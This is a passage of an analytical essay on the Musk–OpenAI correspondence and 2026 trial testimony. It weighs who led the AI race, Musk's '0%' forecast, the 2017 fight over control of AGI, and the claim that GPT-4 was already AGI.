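Brockman preferred to compare "major demonstrations of working systems", and counted two in the previous five years. One was DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and the other was OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot, so on this measure the laboratories were level. He also believed that OpenAI had "the most talent dense team in the field" and that higher pay elsewhere was almost the only reason people left.

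He listed eight further breakthroughs popular among researchers, but these support his case less well than he seems to have thought. DeepMind had produced two of them, Facebook, Nvidia and Google one each, graduate students the other three, and OpenAI none. Brockman pointed out that Sutskever had worked on two of the eight and Durk Kingma on a third, and that both were now at OpenAI. The list was therefore good evidence that OpenAI had hired excellent people, but it also meant that they had done much of their best-known work elsewhere. Goodfellow, who was responsible for another of the eight, had joined OpenAI but had since returned to Google.

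### How well the measures showed who was ahead

| Measure | Google or DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted to ICLR in 2018 | 83 from Google | Not stated in the emails |
| GPUs, July 2017 | About 100,000 at Google Brain | 600 |
| Money, 2016 | About $250 million spent by DeepMind, without compute | About $13 million in revenue |
| Major demonstrations in five years, by Brockman's count | AlphaZero | One-on-one Dota |

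Papers were the weakest of these measures. Google submitted 83 of the conference's more than 900 papers, less than a tenth, although Karpathy wrote that night that Google owned "about a third of all research". A count of papers mostly reflects how many researchers an institution employs and how much it wants them to publish. A laboratory close to AGI might even publish less, as Sutskever had told Musk in 2016 that OpenAI should. A count of conference papers would also have missed OpenAI's most important work of 2018, the first GPT, the language model that led to ChatGPT. OpenAI published that paper on its own website in June.

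GPUs and budgets are better measures of how fast a laboratory could move, but they don't show whether it was moving in a useful direction or using its money well. In June 2019, for example, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates about Google's lead. *Thoughts on OpenAI*, as the email was titled, later became evidence in the American government's antitrust case against Google. Microsoft had taken about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model, even though it had Google's design to follow. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

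Microsoft was about as rich as Google, so it had fallen behind for other reasons. Scott's explanation, in substance, was that its infrastructure was not up to the task and its core deep-learning teams were very small and had limited ambitions. This weakens Karpathy's argument that OpenAI mainly lacked Google-scale capital. But Scott's email also supports the founders' belief that Google was ahead. He was comparing Google's work with his own company's, had looked into the details, and had no part in the quarrel between Musk and OpenAI.

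Demonstrations show that something works, but they are rare, and laboratories choose tasks on which they expect to do well. Brockman counted DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota bot as one demonstration each, but AlphaZero used the same method to master three games, while the Dota bot played a restricted version of one. DeepMind looks somewhat further ahead if the breadth of each result also counts.

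On all this evidence, Google and DeepMind had a large lead in resources and probably a smaller one in results. Brockman didn't deny the lead in resources, and he was asking for a much larger laboratory because of it. He and Musk disagreed about whether a small group of very good people could still catch up. None of their measures could settle that, because nobody knew how much work remained before AGI or what kind of work it was.

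### The estimate of 0%

After Musk announced in February 2018 that he was leaving OpenAI's board, his circle became gloomier about DeepMind. Zilis texted him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and urged him to try. Musk doubted he could do it "in a meaningful way". In July she passed on a rumour from Altman and another friend that some DeepMind staff met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they feared Hassabis was spying on them. The rumour may have made Hassabis seem more dangerous, but it contained no information about DeepMind's technical progress.

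In November Musk told Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI could find the resources to be "an effective counterweight" to Google. He was instead trying to create one through Tesla, which he hoped had "at least a dark horse chance".

Musk made his most quoted prediction in an email on 26 December 2018, headed "I feel I should reiterate". He put the probability of OpenAI "being relevant to DeepMind/Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources" at 0%, adding "Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Altman replied that OpenAI had a good plan and a path to the capital but was not executing fast enough, and asked to meet to discuss how to raise the probability. Musk answered that OpenAI would "only get further behind".

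Musk's December 2018 email estimated OpenAI's chances only if it did not change dramatically, a condition people often leave out. OpenAI (2024) wrote in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its first post about the lawsuit, that Musk had left in February 2018 "saying that our probability of success was 0". He may have put it more bluntly then, ten months before the email. But if OpenAI did change dramatically and then succeeded, its success would not test the estimate in the email.

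OpenAI set up its for-profit company in March 2019, and Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment that July. That was more than seven times the total donated to the nonprofit, which OpenAI puts at roughly $135 million. OpenAI also moved most of its effort from games and robots to language models. Most people would call this a dramatic change in execution and resources, and if it was, ChatGPT's success doesn't refute Musk.

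This defence makes the forecast almost impossible to get wrong. Any small laboratory that catches up with Google will have changed dramatically, so a critic can always say afterwards that the condition was not met. A fair test needs a definition of "dramatic" set before the outcome is known, and Musk gave one when he asked for billions a year immediately.

OpenAI did not get that much money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and about $2 billion more in 2021, which comes to less than $1 billion a year over the nearly four years between Musk's email and ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Google's managers declared a "code red" a few weeks after the release, so OpenAI was by then clearly relevant to Google. Musk was therefore wrong by his own standard for resources. He was closer to being right that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, if he meant a single fundraising round,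 since OpenAI eventually needed a good deal more.

Some evidence also predates Microsoft's investment. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, seven weeks after Musk's email. In June, Scott named OpenAI alongside DeepMind and Google Brain as the laboratories whose ambition was changing how companies built data centres and chips. He had been "highly dismissive" of all three while they were competing to produce game-playing stunts, but took them more seriously once they applied the same infrastructure to language. Microsoft was then considering a deal with OpenAI, which gave him a reason to rate it highly. Still, his judgement is hard to reconcile with a chance of exactly zero.

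Musk probably did not mean zero literally. He ended the email by writing that he really hoped he was wrong, which suggests he was not certain. He was also still advising OpenAI from outside, so he may have chosen the number to shock its leaders into raising more money. If so, it is poor evidence of what he privately believed, though his messages to Zilis and Newell suggest he would have given a low probability in private too.

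Altman shared more of this view than OpenAI's later criticism of Musk suggests. In October 2020, after GPT-3 came out, he texted Musk that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". He was defending the Microsoft deal, which Musk had just attacked in public, so he had reason to stress the need for money. But OpenAI says that by 2017 the founders all understood they would need billions of dollars a year. The other founders disagreed with Musk about where to get the money and who should be in control.

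Musk claimed unconditionally that Tesla was the only path, and he was wrong, because another large company paid for OpenAI's growth. He and Karpathy had overlooked that one of Google's commercial rivals might be as worried as they were.

Little of the published correspondence shows how DeepMind saw the contest. *Book review* reports that Hassabis chose Google in 2014 mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute, while Musk's ability to raise the money looked doubtful. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine*, so this account may partly reflect how Hassabis now prefers to explain the sale. If the account is accurate, Hassabis concluded four years before Karpathy did that an independent laboratory would struggle to pay for AGI. *Book review* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown it was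 possible, but hard.

DeepMind's leaders don't seem to have thought they were about to build AGI. Shane Legg, who founded the company with Hassabis, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that his forecast for human-level AI had an average date of 2028, with 2025 the most likely year. That is about as early as Sutskever's 2017 forecast, but several years later than the period in which Musk had worried that DeepMind might succeed.

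Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, and Hassabis runs the combined lab. Telecomlive's *When Elon Musk told Sam Altman that OpenAI is on path of certain failure* reports that by December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" of his own because of competition from Google's Gemini and from Anthropic. A year later, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google has proved very hard to beat, as Musk expected, but he was wrong that its lead would soon make everyone else irrelevant.

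### Fear of a rival and belief in a short timeline

The founders' alarm about Google doesn't show that they expected AGI soon. Fear of a rival depends less on when AGI will arrive than on who is likely to build it first and how bad that would be. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can still be very afraid of Google if he thinks its lead will keep growing.

Scott's email is the clearest example of someone fearing Google's lead without saying when AGI would arrive. He was "very, very worried" about Google's search results and Gmail's ability to finish people's sentences, which he called "scarily good". He doesn't mention AGI in the readable parts of the email, though he may have discussed it in the large part that is blacked out. But his commercial worries were enough to explain the urgency, and Nadella replied that the email explained why he wanted the OpenAI deal.

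Musk feared AGI and, like Sutskever and Brockman, feared that one man would control it. But "certain failure relative to Google" is a prediction about which laboratory would get there first, and he could have made it whether he expected Google to build AGI in 2022 or in 2045. His demand for billions "immediately" suggests that he thought time was short, but he might instead have believed that a gap in talent and hardware becomes harder to close every year, however far away AGI is.

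The two beliefs can strengthen each other, though. If AGI is close, a laboratory that is behind has little time to catch up, so today's leader will probably win. A short timeline is therefore a reason to fear whoever is ahead. Believing that a competitor is ahead can also make AGI seem closer, particularly to someone with Musk's rule of always overestimating competitors. Suppose that only one laboratory can build AGI and that it has a 5% chance of succeeding each year, so the average wait is 20 years. Someone who doubles that estimate to 10%, to be on the safe side, will expect to wait only 10 years, though nothing about the technology has changed.

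Fear of a rival can also make AGI actually arrive sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a second laboratory joins the race and each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of succeeding each year. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the average wait falls from 20 years to just over 10. Something like this happened with OpenAI. Musk helped to start it because he was afraid of Google. Microsoft later invested in it partly for the same reason, as Confino (2024) and Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* describe, and OpenAI's success then pushed Google to move faster.

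Brockman had anticipated some of this danger. In his January 2018 reply to Musk, he wrote that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" to build AGI. In the same email he asked for custom chips, a massive data centre and a much larger staff.

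## What the negotiations and later testimony show

What people give up for a belief can be better evidence of it than what they write when asking for money. In the second half of 2017, OpenAI's founders negotiated with Musk over a new for-profit company, and the records show what each of them would and would not accept. Some of their choices fit an expectation of AGI within several years, but people who mainly wanted money or control might have made many of the same choices whenever they expected AGI to arrive.

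A founder's choice is evidence that they expected AGI soon only if a founder who expected it later would have been less likely to make the same choice. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of founders who expected AGI within ten years would insist on limits to any one person's control over it, and that 60% of founders who expected it in fifty years would do the same. If the two expectations seemed equally likely at first, learning that a founder had insisted on such limits would raise the probability that they expected AGI within ten years from 50% to only 60%.

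### The dispute over control

In its first post about the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that in early 2017 it "began calculating how much compute an AGI might plausibly require". The $10 billion figure in Sutskever's July memo may have come from this work. Few people would work out the cost of a machine they expected to remain impossible for decades, but anyone who wanted to raise billions would also have needed such a figure.

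Musk linked the new company to technical progress. On the night of 11 August, after the Dota bot's win, he told the others that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the win "the triggering event". He may have thought that AGI had come closer. But they had been discussing a new structure since July, and the publicity from the win also made it a good time to look for investors.

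On 28 August Zilis sent Musk notes summarising a long conversation with Brockman and Sutskever as seven unanswered questions. Most were about ordinary business matters, such as how to divide the shares and how much to raise. She thought the two men would accept Musk having nearly full control if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. The only demand she identified as non-negotiable was "an ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI "if it's created". Others had to share power over the company after an initial two to three years, whatever happened to the founders. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

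If the company had started that autumn, the initial period would have ended between late 2019 and late 2020. Sutskever had told Musk in July that experiments large enough for AGI might be possible in 2021 at the earliest. So the two men would have let Musk run the company at first, but made him share power shortly before AGI might, by Sutskever's forecast, come within reach.

The match is striking but may be a coincidence. Two or three years is also about how long a start-up might take to bring in more large investors, who would want their own seats on the board. A founder who expected AGI in 2050 would still want the limit in writing at the start, because someone with full control has little reason to agree to one later.

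Musk set out his terms on 13 September, in an email that OpenAI published. He would have the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats, and he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected this to "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 people, or more likely 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". With 16 directors he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he gave the jury a similar account in 2026, saying he had intended his majority stake to shrink quickly.

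However, under Musk's terms nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once he had filled his four seats, his appointees could have kept the board at seven for as long as they liked. That would alarm someone who expected AGI within a few years, but also anyone who didn't want Musk as a permanent boss.

A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk the letter headed "Honest Thoughts", which told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". If the project succeeded, they wrote, this would prove to be "the highest stakes conversation the world has seen". They were happy to give up shares and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire, but they would not go ahead until all four men had talked about who would control AGI. Musk ended the discussions and said he would not fund OpenAI again until they had firmly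 committed to stay. Because the letter put their largest source of money at risk, it is better evidence of sincere concern than a statement made without such a risk.

The September statement by Sutskever and one of the readers of his July memo is also the best evidence that their forecasts had not been guiding their decisions. They admitted that "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success", because the idea had seemed "so hubristic", and that they had let the thought of a financial return in two or three years drive their choices. They compared their attitude with that of AI experts who dismiss safety because "they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Sutskever had written his forecast only ten weeks earlier. He could have believed it and still not acted on it, but anyone who reads the memo as a settled conviction has to explain why he and one of its readers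 described themselves this way in September.

They also admitted that they had been ready to "sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug" while Altman "stood his ground", so they had nearly dropped the one demand that Zilis had described as non-negotiable. Altman's conduct in the negotiation is weak evidence of his timeline. His firmness suggests that he took AGI seriously, but in the same letter they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They could not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. The two men had worked closely with him for almost two years and couldn't tell whether he was thinking about AGI or his own position.

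The letter contains no date for AGI. Sutskever and Brockman wrote about what would happen "once the company is actually on track to AGI", which implies they did not think it was on track yet.

### What they did about money

Brockman looked at Musk's conduct for evidence of what Musk believed about AGI. In a journal entry from 6 November 2017, partly reproduced in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he wrote that Zilis had told him Musk would not put personal money on the line or give up on Mars. Brockman asked, "if he really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first" and that it would change everything, "then why not?"

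"First" presumably means before people settle on Mars, so Brockman evidently understood Musk to expect AGI sooner than that. We can't infer a year from this, because Musk was then saying publicly that he hoped to fly people to Mars in 2024 but that a self-sustaining city there would take many decades.

Musk's donations to OpenAI came to well under 1% of his fortune, but their size doesn't prove that he expected AGI late. PBS reports that he made them between December 2015 and May 2017, so they ended two months before Sutskever sent him a memo with dates for AGI. According to Lopatto (2026), Brockman testified that Musk's engagement "depended directly on how likely he thought it was we'd succeed". Someone who expects AGI in five years but thinks OpenAI has no chance of building it first has little reason to donate.

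Musk's willingness to wait is harder to reconcile with a short timeline. OpenAI claims in its post that in the autumn of 2017 Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk might still agree to a for-profit company, but not for another six to nine months. He wanted some distance from the negotiations and time to increase production of Tesla's Model 3. Nine months was an eighth of the six years between Sutskever's memo and his earliest date for AGI. Musk had a strong reason to put Tesla first, because it was in serious trouble, and OpenAI, which made the claim public, was his opponent in court. If the claim is accurate, though, Musk did not think AGI needed his attention that winter.

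Brockman was not obviously in a hurry either. In the November entry he wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Less than three months later he asked Musk to back a major expansion. The journal entry may be no more candid than that request, even though he had no donor to persuade when he wrote it. The line about money comes just after the words "statement must be", so he seems to have been drafting what he and Sutskever would tell Musk. He may have played down the need for money because they wanted time to see what they could raise without accepting Musk's conditions.

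In his best-known diary entry, from 2017, Greg Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" This is probably the August entry described in the Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*, in which he weighed money against the mission. In his deposition he called becoming a billionaire a secondary motivation but said "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). At the trial, he explained the $1 billion as an outcome that would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, Local News Matters reported.

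Brockman's stake could have reached $1 billion without AGI. Zilis thought that he and Sutskever would each end up with slightly more than a tenth of Musk's stake, and by early September Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the company. That would have given Brockman about 5% or 6%, which would be worth $1 billion if the company were worth $17 billion to $20 billion, less than investors thought Airbnb was worth at the time. Someone who confidently expected to own a twentieth of the first company to build AGI, and to keep the profits, would hardly have needed to ask what would get him to $1 billion. Brockman may have expected most of the profits to go to the public, or he may have been imagining what would happen if AGI took longer than he hoped. Either way, he was planning for a successful technology company, not necessarily one that had built AGI.

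The plan for investors came closer to assuming AGI. On 25 March 2018 Zilis told Musk that Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times the original sum if OpenAI reached "some semblance of money-making AGI". People bother to cap a return only if they think it could get that high. But the cap doesn't show when they thought that could happen, since an investment grows 50-fold in six years at 92% a year and in twenty years at 22% a year. OpenAI's founders would also have lost nothing by making the offer if AGI never arrived. Zilis added that four or five large companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", so the investors may not have believed in the large returns.

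A later plan would have been riskier for people who expected AGI to take a long time. In the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in March 2019, OpenAI said it hoped to work out how to make money "only once we've created safe AGI", though it was open to licensing and other income that would not distract it. Three months earlier, Altman had told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years. A company that planned to wait thirty years for its first product would have struggled to attract investors. But OpenAI had not committed to this plan, and it started selling access to its language models in June 2020.

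### Ambition as a rival explanation

Musk's demand for control, and his anger when he was refused it, could have arisen at any company, so they can be explained without any belief about AGI. OpenAI's January 2026 post claims that he wanted full control because he had been "burned by not having it in the past", and that he said he needed and deserved most of the shares. He also ran his other companies. Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a 2017 meeting after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me", Brockman said, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026).

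OpenAI also claims that when the founders discussed succession, Musk surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Altman described the conversation in court. The remark fits a long timeline slightly better than a short one, because Musk was 46 and his oldest children were 13. But he may only have been answering a question about what would happen if he died unexpectedly.

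Sutskever and Brockman's choices make more sense if they thought the company might build AGI while Musk was still in charge than if they mostly wanted personal power. If they had mostly wanted power, they should have objected most to Musk's control in the first few years, when he could have fired them before their shares were worth anything. Instead, they were willing to accept his control in those years and objected to his control afterward. They also offered to give up their shares in the same letter that raised the problem of AGI.

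Still, they had other reasons to refuse him. Tom's Hardware reports that Brockman wrote, next to the line about $1 billion, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." If the entry is from August, he was thinking about escaping Musk's control before he and Sutskever wrote to Musk about the danger of a dictatorship. In court he described Musk as someone who did not understand AI, according to ABC7 News, which would have been a good reason to refuse him control of any AI company. Offering in a letter to give up shares was also easier than actually giving them up.

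According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), the judge accepted that one reading of Brockman's journal would support Musk's claim of fraud, while others might be innocent. Brockman was also thinking aloud, so a line may record a worry or a passing wish rather than a settled conclusion.

The two explanations are compatible, because AGI would make both money and control more valuable. The same people could easily worry about dictatorship and care about how many shares they received. The negotiations make it likely that Sutskever and Brockman thought AGI might arrive during the company's life, perhaps within ten or twenty years, but they do not show that either man expected it by 2025.

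### What the witnesses said about AGI

Musk is the only witness known to have given the jury a date. He testified on 28 April 2026 that AGI is "when the AI becomes as smart as any human", or arguably smarter than any human, and guessed that AI would probably be that smart "as soon as next year" (Lopatto and Robertson (2026), in The Verge's live coverage). This definition could mean an AI that matches an ordinary person, or one that matches the best person in every field, which would be much harder to build. "Arguably smarter than any human" suggests that he meant something closer to the second.

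In January Musk had told an audience in Davos that AI could become smarter than any human by the end of 2026, according to Air Mail. Three months later he gave 2027 as the earliest date. The change is small, and he left room for a later date both times. Either forecast is harder to reconcile with the claim in his 2024 lawsuit that GPT-4 was already AGI.

Musk is not known to have testified about when, in 2017, he expected AGI to arrive. He described his fears instead. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he told the jury he had met President Obama in 2015 because "I really just wanted to warn him about AI", and that he had talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone". He also testified that the for-profit company was supposed to end once somebody had figured out AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in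 trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). If the founders did agree to that, they must have expected AGI within the lifetime of a company, but Musk's detailed terms of 13 September 2017 include no such ending.

Brockman testified that when Musk left OpenAI in 2018, Musk told him he would start a competitor inside Tesla to build AGI, and would keep the work secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it" (*Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026)). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee told the court Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's plan for AGI. Musk evidently thought AGI was close enough to start working on, but he did not found a company devoted to it until 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. That was a long delay if he expected AGI within a few years.

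Altman testified that AGI should not be under any one person's control, Fortune (2026) reported. According to ABC7 News, he also said he almost didn't start OpenAI because he thought Google was so far ahead that it would be hopeless. It is unclear whether anyone asked him or Brockman under oath what year they had expected AGI.

Of the witnesses, Sutskever's answer would matter most, because he wrote the only detailed forecast. In the published parts of his deposition on 1 October 2025, he discussed who would control AGI but didn't define it or say when it would arrive, although he gave Patel his range of 5 to 20 years the next month. He thought the person in charge would most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing one would be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get the job.

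At the trial, Sutskever said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI (The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). He also recalled that OpenAI had needed the money for a computer as big as the human brain. This comes closest to explaining his 2017 forecast, but he gave no year.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella spoke more about his company's reasons for backing OpenAI than about AGI. He said he was proud that Microsoft had taken the risk "when no one else was willing", according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. But he also said that Microsoft's motives had always been commercial and that it had expected promotional benefits in return for cheap computing, Quartz (2026) reported. The emails support this. In September 2016 an aide to Musk told him that Microsoft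 had dropped its request for OpenAI to promote its products as part of a $50 million computing deal. Microsoft could also have wanted AGI, but nothing in this account required it to expect AGI soon.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified as an expert on AI, told the court that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead over everyone else, ABC7 News reported. This helps to explain why the founders fought over control, but Russell was describing what would follow AGI, and he is not known to have given a date for it either. Jurors also learned how Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI in their contract, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). The contract used that definition to divide rights between the two companies, so it need not match what any of the witnesses personally meant by the word.

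### Why the old emails count for more

By 2026 every witness knew about ChatGPT, and people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. Details can also fade quickly. When a lawyer asked Sutskever at his deposition whether he had resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, less than a year and a half earlier, he said he did not remember but that it "sounds within the range". His resignation was one of the most important events of his career, and a witness would find it much harder to remember whether AGI had seemed six or ten years away in 2017.

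The witnesses also had a lot of money at stake. Sutskever said his share of OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes the pressure on Brockman over his larger stake. Musk was preparing to sell shares in SpaceX, which owned his AI company, so a forecast that AI would soon surpass everyone could have helped him with investors. None of them gained much by saying that in 2017 they had expected AGI in a particular year. But they did have reasons to remember AGI differently, OpenAI's witnesses as something that had always needed billions of dollars and Musk as something too dangerous to leave to Altman.

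The records support only some of the testimony. Musk's claim that he expected his control to shrink matches his email from the time. Altman recalled thinking the contest hopeless, but he didn't say so in his first email to Musk, where he guessed that they could recruit many of the top 50 people. He may have had doubts that he left out of a proposal. Brockman's account of a secret AGI project at Tesla is harder to reconcile with Zilis's March 2018 report that Karpathy was drafting a possible announcement presenting Tesla as a "full-stack AI lab". Perhaps Musk wanted to publicise the laboratory and hide its ultimate goal.

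Testimony that agrees with an email may not be independent evidence. Lawyers showed the witnesses their old messages and questioned them line by line, so a witness may have been remembering the document rather than the belief behind it. Testimony is more useful where nobody wrote anything down, as with Musk's parting conversation with Brockman, and where a lawyer can make the author explain an unclear phrase. A direct question might have clarified what Sutskever meant by "in as little as four years" and what Brockman meant by "≤10 years". The judge limited evidence about AI's dangers, which Lopatto (2026) recorded as "Issues of extinction are excluded", but this would not obviously have stopped a lawyer from asking either man what year he had in mind.

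## The claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

When Musk first sued OpenAI, on 29 February 2024, he alleged that GPT-4, the language model the company had released in March 2023, was already AGI. If he was right, AGI arrived in the first year of the 2023 to 2025 period that Sutskever had picked out in 2017. GPT-4 fit the loosest definition of AGI in use but fell well short of OpenAI's own. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

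### Why Microsoft's licence depended on it

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), Willison traces this exception to the companies' first deal in July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The exception still applied in September 2020, when OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an earlier language model. According to OpenAI's website, its board would determine when the company had attained AGI. So if GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it, despite having already built the model into its Office software.

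Musk was not a party to Microsoft's licence, so he needed another basis for asking a court to rule on it. His lawyers relied on the alleged Founding Agreement, under which OpenAI had supposedly promised to develop AGI for humanity and not for any company's shareholders. The *Complaint* (Chu, Heinrich, Jablon and colleagues, 2024) asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and lay outside the licence. It sought the same ruling for Q*, a secret OpenAI project, or for other models in development. It also asked for an order that OpenAI keep making its research and technology available to the public.

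These requests are hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. Musk's lawyers described AGI as "perhaps the greatest existential threat we face today", but asked OpenAI to open up a system that they said was AGI. They accepted that OpenAI could hold things back for safety, but argued that it had kept GPT-4's design secret to make money. Yet the public had been using GPT-4 for almost a year without anything resembling a catastrophe, so either AGI is less dangerous than they wrote, or GPT-4 was not the kind of AGI they were warning about.

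### Two definitions in one complaint

Musk's lawyers first defined AGI as "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". The phrase "like a human" can mean that the machine handles many kinds of task, as people do, or that it handles them about as well as people do.

If breadth is enough to make a system AGI, Musk had a good case. His lawyers told the history of AI as a move from narrow systems to general ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, could only play chess. Deep learning gave engineers one method for many problems, but they still had to train a system for each. With GPT-2, in 2019, a user could ask for a new task in ordinary language. Researchers later found that GPT-3 could reason through an unfamiliar problem if the user added the words "Let's think step by step". GPT-4 was much better at all of this, and the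 same model could write a program, explain a contract and discuss a medical case. Altman didn't define "the first general AI" when he proposed in 2015 to create it, so a reader could reasonably have thought that GPT-4 was roughly what he had promised.

Some well-known researchers had already taken a similar view. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, published an essay arguing that the leading language models were already AGI, despite their flaws. The next month a group at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels and put ChatGPT on the lowest level that counted as AGI, "emerging AGI", meaning it was about as good as an unskilled person.

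But breadth alone is too loose a test for AGI. GPT-3 could also attempt a wide variety of tasks, and Musk's lawyers accepted that the GPT-3 licence covered "pre-AGI technology". They therefore had to point to a level of ability that GPT-4 had reached and GPT-3 had not.

Musk's lawyers also quoted OpenAI's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and tried to show that GPT-4 met it. They wrote that, by OpenAI's own measures, GPT-4 was already superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". This is much weaker than what the definition requires. A wide variety of tasks can still be a small share of the total, and a task is only part of someone's work. GPT-4 could draft a clause for a lawyer, but it could not find out what the client wanted, follow the case for six months and notice when the other side changed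 its position. The lawyers' argument also left out autonomy, and in 2023 GPT-4 mostly just answered questions as people typed them.

### The exam scores

Musk's lawyers cited three exam results as evidence that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average person. On the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, they put its score in the 90th percentile. On the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, it reached the 99th, and it got 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers.

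The bar result, which OpenAI had publicised heavily, was already in dispute. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the claim that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI had cited no source for its figure. The nearest match was an unofficial conversion from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which put a score of 300 out of 400 in the 90th percentile, two points above GPT-4's score of 298.

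February is a poor month for such a comparison because most February candidates failed the exam the previous July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were retaking it. Martínez calculated where GPT-4's score would fall in three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the exam in July | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
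| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

His summary gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the people who passed. For the last two groups he had to assume that scores follow a bell curve, so the figures are estimates. He reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half but doubted the grading of the essays. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

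Musk's lawyers could have conceded all of this without weakening their case much. They needed to show that GPT-4 reasons better than the average human, and people who take the bar exam are a harder comparison because they have already finished law school. A machine that does about as well as a typical newly qualified lawyer would still be remarkable.

A more serious weakness of the exam as evidence is that passing it is not the same as practising law. Martínez points out that it covers general legal principles rather than the law of any one state, and that lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. People must also take the exam without notes, whereas GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of text and in effect took it with the books open. An exam can predict how well a person will do the job because people who pass usually have many other abilities it doesn't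 test, such as remembering last week's meeting, but GPT-4 lacked some of these.

Musk's lawyers also chose three of GPT-4's best results. A fair sample would have suggested a system that was brilliant at some things and mediocre at others. GPT-4 scored in about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the same GRE. On a school exam in English literature, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, no better than the model before it.

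The Decoder objected to the claim about reasoning at the time and pointed to GAIA, a set of questions that are easy for people but take several steps, such as looking up a fact and then using it in a calculation. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with extra tools answered 15%, according to results published in November 2023. GAIA comes closer than the bar exam to testing ordinary office work.

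### What Microsoft's researchers wrote

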